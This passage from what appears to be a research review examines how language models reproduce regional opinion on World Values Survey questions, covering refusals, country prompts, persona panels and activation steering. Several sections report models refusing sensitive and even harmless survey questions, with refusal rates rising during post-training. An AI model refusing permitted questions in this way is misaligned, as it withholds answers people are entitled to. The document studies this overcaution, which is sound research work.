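The difference of 0.028 held up in several checks. It was 0.025 when the researchers compared refused and answered cases of the same question. Human annotators found that 27% of a sample of supposed refusals contained an answer, but excluding likely errors of this kind raised the difference to 0.030. The full distributions of unexpressed answers were also closer to the survey than those of the free answers. Unexpressed answers had no such advantage on the moderate questions.

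But the result depends on the choice of questions. When the researchers used a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, including the original 29, the difference in average scores disappeared and the difference in distributions shrank. They infer that the effect is specific to the topics that safety training targets most directly. But with only 29 questions, a different selection might have given another result. The scores for individual questions are also unstable. Reversing the labels of the answer options changed one model's scores by an average of 0.147, about five times the main difference.

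Uncertainty could also make the unexpressed answers look more accurate, because the measure favors answers near the middle of the scale. In Libya, the average rating for whether homosexuality is justifiable is 1.1 out of 10. A model that knows nothing about Libya and spreads its probability evenly over the options would miss by about half as much as one that freely answers 10. Comparing the unexpressed answers with an even spread would show how much of the difference arises this way.

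The unexpressed answers also contained little information about particular countries. In most models, they favored the named country's most common answer only slightly, if at all, over other countries' most common answers. A model might therefore have learned that people in the region tend to be conservative, but not how Libyans differ from Lebanese.

### Refused questions and wrong answers

Zahraei and colleagues classify 11 of the 29 sensitive questions as suppressed, because models often refused them but were fairly accurate when they did answer. Models answered nine others readily but inaccurately, and most of these were about gender equality. They answered the remaining nine readily and accurately. The researchers argue that better prompts can help with the suppressed questions, but that only training on regional data is likely to correct the wrong answers.

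The results by topic are less tidy. The table gives averages for instruction-tuned models that answered in the role of a citizen.

| Topic | Questions | Refused | Agreement when answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ acceptance | 3 | 42% | 0.58 |
| Domestic violence | 3 | 27% | 0.84 |
| Gender equality | 8 | 22% | 0.58 |
| Religious tolerance | 6 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Social stigma | 2 | 12% | 0.48 |
| Racial and ethnic tolerance | 3 | 7% | 0.69 |
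| Other | 4 | 35% | 0.79 |

The study treats LGBTQ+ acceptance as a clear example of suppression, but the models' answers on it were no closer to local opinion than their answers on gender equality. A score of 0.58 is an error of almost four points on a ten-point scale. Domestic violence is a better example, because models refused more than a quarter of the questions but answered the others accurately. Refusals can't explain the inaccurate answers that models gave freely on gender equality. Those answers could come from pretraining text or from the example answers in post-training, and the study can't separate the two.

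### Do refusals reflect developers' policies?

These refusals are the closest evidence so far on developer policy, because they concern subjects that companies' safety rules often cover. They became more common in Olmo 3 32B at each stage after SFT.

| Stage | Sensitive questions refused | Agreement when answered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
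| After reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

The base model's failures to answer probably have little to do with policy, because base models in the study did not single out sensitive questions. Failures to answer later increased, but the remaining answers were no less accurate, which fits the idea that later training added refusals without removing what the model had learned.

Refusal rates also differed greatly between developers. On average, the instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones. For ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, the difference was 37.6 percentage points. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than harmless ones, and its answers to the sensitive questions came closest to regional opinion. Accurate answers on these subjects therefore don't require frequent refusals.

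But the same pattern could arise without a written rule. Raters may prefer a cautious reply because a question makes them uncomfortable, and a model trained on another model's answers can copy that model's refusals. The Olmo results also don't fit a simple policy explanation. The 32-billion-parameter model refused sensitive questions 25.3 points more often than harmless ones, compared with 9.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the same recipe. The largest increase came during reinforcement learning, even though much of that stage used tasks with checkable answers. To isolate the effect of policy, a developer could have the same raters judge the same replies under two sets of rules, then train a copy of the model on each set of ratings.

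*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) also found refusals on the same subjects. Models playing survey respondents mostly refused questions on sensitive topics, such as homosexuality and domestic violence, and SFT largely removed these refusals. The paper suggests that safety training may be the cause, but Llama 3.1 8B also often refused a much less sensitive question about protecting the environment. On American politics, *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that alignment training left a model's internal partisan structure intact but stopped it from affecting the output.

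Refusals could contribute to the skew, even though refusing a question doesn't itself express a Western view, if models refused mainly when their likely answer was conservative. For example, a model might decline to say that homosexuality is never justifiable but readily say that it always is, which would make its recorded answers look more liberal than the full set. The small advantage of the unexpressed answers is compatible with this, but the inaccurate answers on gender equality need another explanation.

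### Naming the country

Some of these refusals disappear when models are asked for a prediction. When Zahraei and colleagues asked how an average citizen would respond, models refused 17.6% of the sensitive questions, compared with 24.1% when asked to imagine being a citizen. Their answers also agreed more closely with local opinion. As with Aya Expanse, many of the models contained more information about the region's opinions than their default answers showed.

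*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared several ways of naming a country in a prompt. It used 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages, covering 13 countries, and tested four models: Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the gap between a model's answers and the survey, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The starting gap is for the plain question in English, and a negative number means the gap grew.

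| Model | Starting gap (approximate) | Local language only | User says where they are from | Model answers as a citizen | Model predicts a citizen's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

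Even the best prompt closed only about a fifth of the gap for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and less for the others. Some of the gap would remain no matter how much the models knew, because the study compares a single answer with the answers of a whole population. Gemini's result is less certain because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction prompts.

The prompts helped most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and least for Britain, Canada and the United States. For those three, Qwen's predictions were less accurate than its answers to the plain English questions. Tao and colleagues similarly found that naming Finland or Switzerland made GPT-4o less accurate. Models seem to handle large, well-known contrasts better than small corrections to answers that were already close.

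All four models improved most on religion, while trust in institutions and attitudes to democracy remained difficult. GPT-5.4 overestimated trust in institutions in India and did not predict the unusually high trust that people report in China. It also predicted that people in Argentina and Colombia would be more optimistic about science than the world average, when they are less optimistic.

Regional training did not make local views easier to bring out. When asked for predictions, Jais 2, a small model built for Arabic, gave answers that moved an average of 0.022 further from opinion in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, while GPT-5.4's answers moved 0.114 closer.

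### Panels of personas

A prompt that names a country usually produces one imagined citizen, who can't represent disagreement within that country. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, instead combined the model's responses under four personas based on the World Values Survey. Three represent young, middle-aged and older people, and the fourth represents the country as a whole. The method, called DISCA, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It averages the model's preferences under the four personas, makes a small correction, and pulls each decision toward earlier decisions for the same country.

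The main test used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. People around the world had answered the same kind of dilemmas, and their answers give each country a score on six preferences, such as saving the young over the old or more lives over fewer. DISCA reduced the distance between the models' scores and the human scores in 20 countries by 10% to 24% for six of the seven models, and by 3% for the smallest. The researchers also tried describing the country's values in a single prompt on one model, which barely helped.

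The distance grew for some countries. For Iran, it grew on three of the seven models, rising from 0.397 to 0.530 on Microsoft's Phi-4. Three models also became less accurate for Japan, and three for Vietnam, though mostly by smaller amounts. On a separate set of questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa, DISCA did worse than simpler prompting methods. Half of the countries in that set had no detailed survey data for building personas.

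Much of the improvement did not depend on using the right country's personas. DISCA reduced the average distance for Qwen2.5-7B by about 0.09, and swapping in another country's personas increased it by only 0.001 to 0.003. With a larger Qwen model, the swap increased it by about 0.02. Less extreme decisions also tend to lower the distance, so a method can improve the score by making the model more moderate everywhere.

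The persona descriptions also add outside information, because they summarize people's survey answers. Improvement with personas is therefore weaker evidence that the model already had the knowledge than improvement from naming only the country. On GlobalOpinionQA, DISCA brought Qwen2.5-7B closer to opinion in 15 countries, reducing the Jensen–Shannon distance from 0.367 to 0.319. But in a second test, on Pew questions with several options, averaging the personas' probabilities worked better than DISCA.

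### Steering along the cultural map

Researchers can also change a model's answers by altering its internal activity while it runs. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tried this on three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They turned the ten questions behind the cultural map into 600 dilemmas about family, work and the law. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with days off that employees can choose.

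Each dilemma has two options, one for each end of an axis. For half of the dilemmas, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity with each option and calculated the average difference between the two. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activity while it answered the other dilemmas, which moved its choices toward one end of the axis. Subtracting it moved them toward the other end.

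Without any steering, all three models gave more secular and self-expressive answers to the dilemmas than to the direct survey questions, so the dilemmas did not reveal hidden traditional views. The models had refused some of the survey questions and given ratings near the middle of the scale on others, which may have made the skew look smaller than it was.

The researchers tried to move the models toward Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. A detailed profile based on survey answers worked better than just naming the country, especially for India and Vietnam. Adding steering to the profile brought all three models closer still on average, but Llama moved only a little.

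Steering the models along one axis also shifted them along the other, by 0.72 to 0.81 units for every unit of intended shift. The two axes are also correlated among real countries, but only at 0.47. It would therefore be hard to steer a model toward the values of a country that is secular but places a strong emphasis on security, since making the model more secular would also move it away from security and toward self-expression.

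Dang and colleagues also used each country's real position on the map to choose how strongly to steer, so their results show that steering can move the models' answers toward India's position, but not that the models had encoded that position. The models do contain a general direction from traditional to secular values, so they probably learned something about traditional values.

### Local knowledge or stereotypes?

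A model can answer accurately about a country by relying on a stereotype. If it assumes that people in Arab countries are religious and socially conservative, it will correctly predict that most Libyans reject homosexuality, because opinion there is so one-sided. Questions on which a country departs from its stereotype are a better test of what the model knows about the country. GPT-5.4's errors about trust in China and science in Latin America suggest that its knowledge of countries is uneven and often coarse.

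Models also blur the differences between neighboring countries. In the study by Zahraei and colleagues, models prompted in English gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 46.5% of questions. When prompted in Arabic, they did so on 66.5%, although opinion varies considerably across the region. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models tend to understate moral differences between countries.

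*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of moral values in 48 countries with survey answers from 90,802 people. The estimates were more accurate for Western societies, and the stereotyping was especially strong for the Middle East. The paper's preprint, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, reports that GPT models overestimated how much people value care and underestimated how much they value purity.

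*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* found that telling a model which country the user lives in can also make its stories more alike and more stereotypical. Steering the model's internal activity toward the local culture kept the stories more varied and less stereotypical. The model had evidently learned more about these cultures than the country prompts brought out.

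Accurate predictions of other people's values show only that a model has information about those values, which it could have learned in pretraining. The advice it gives also depends on which view it uses by default.
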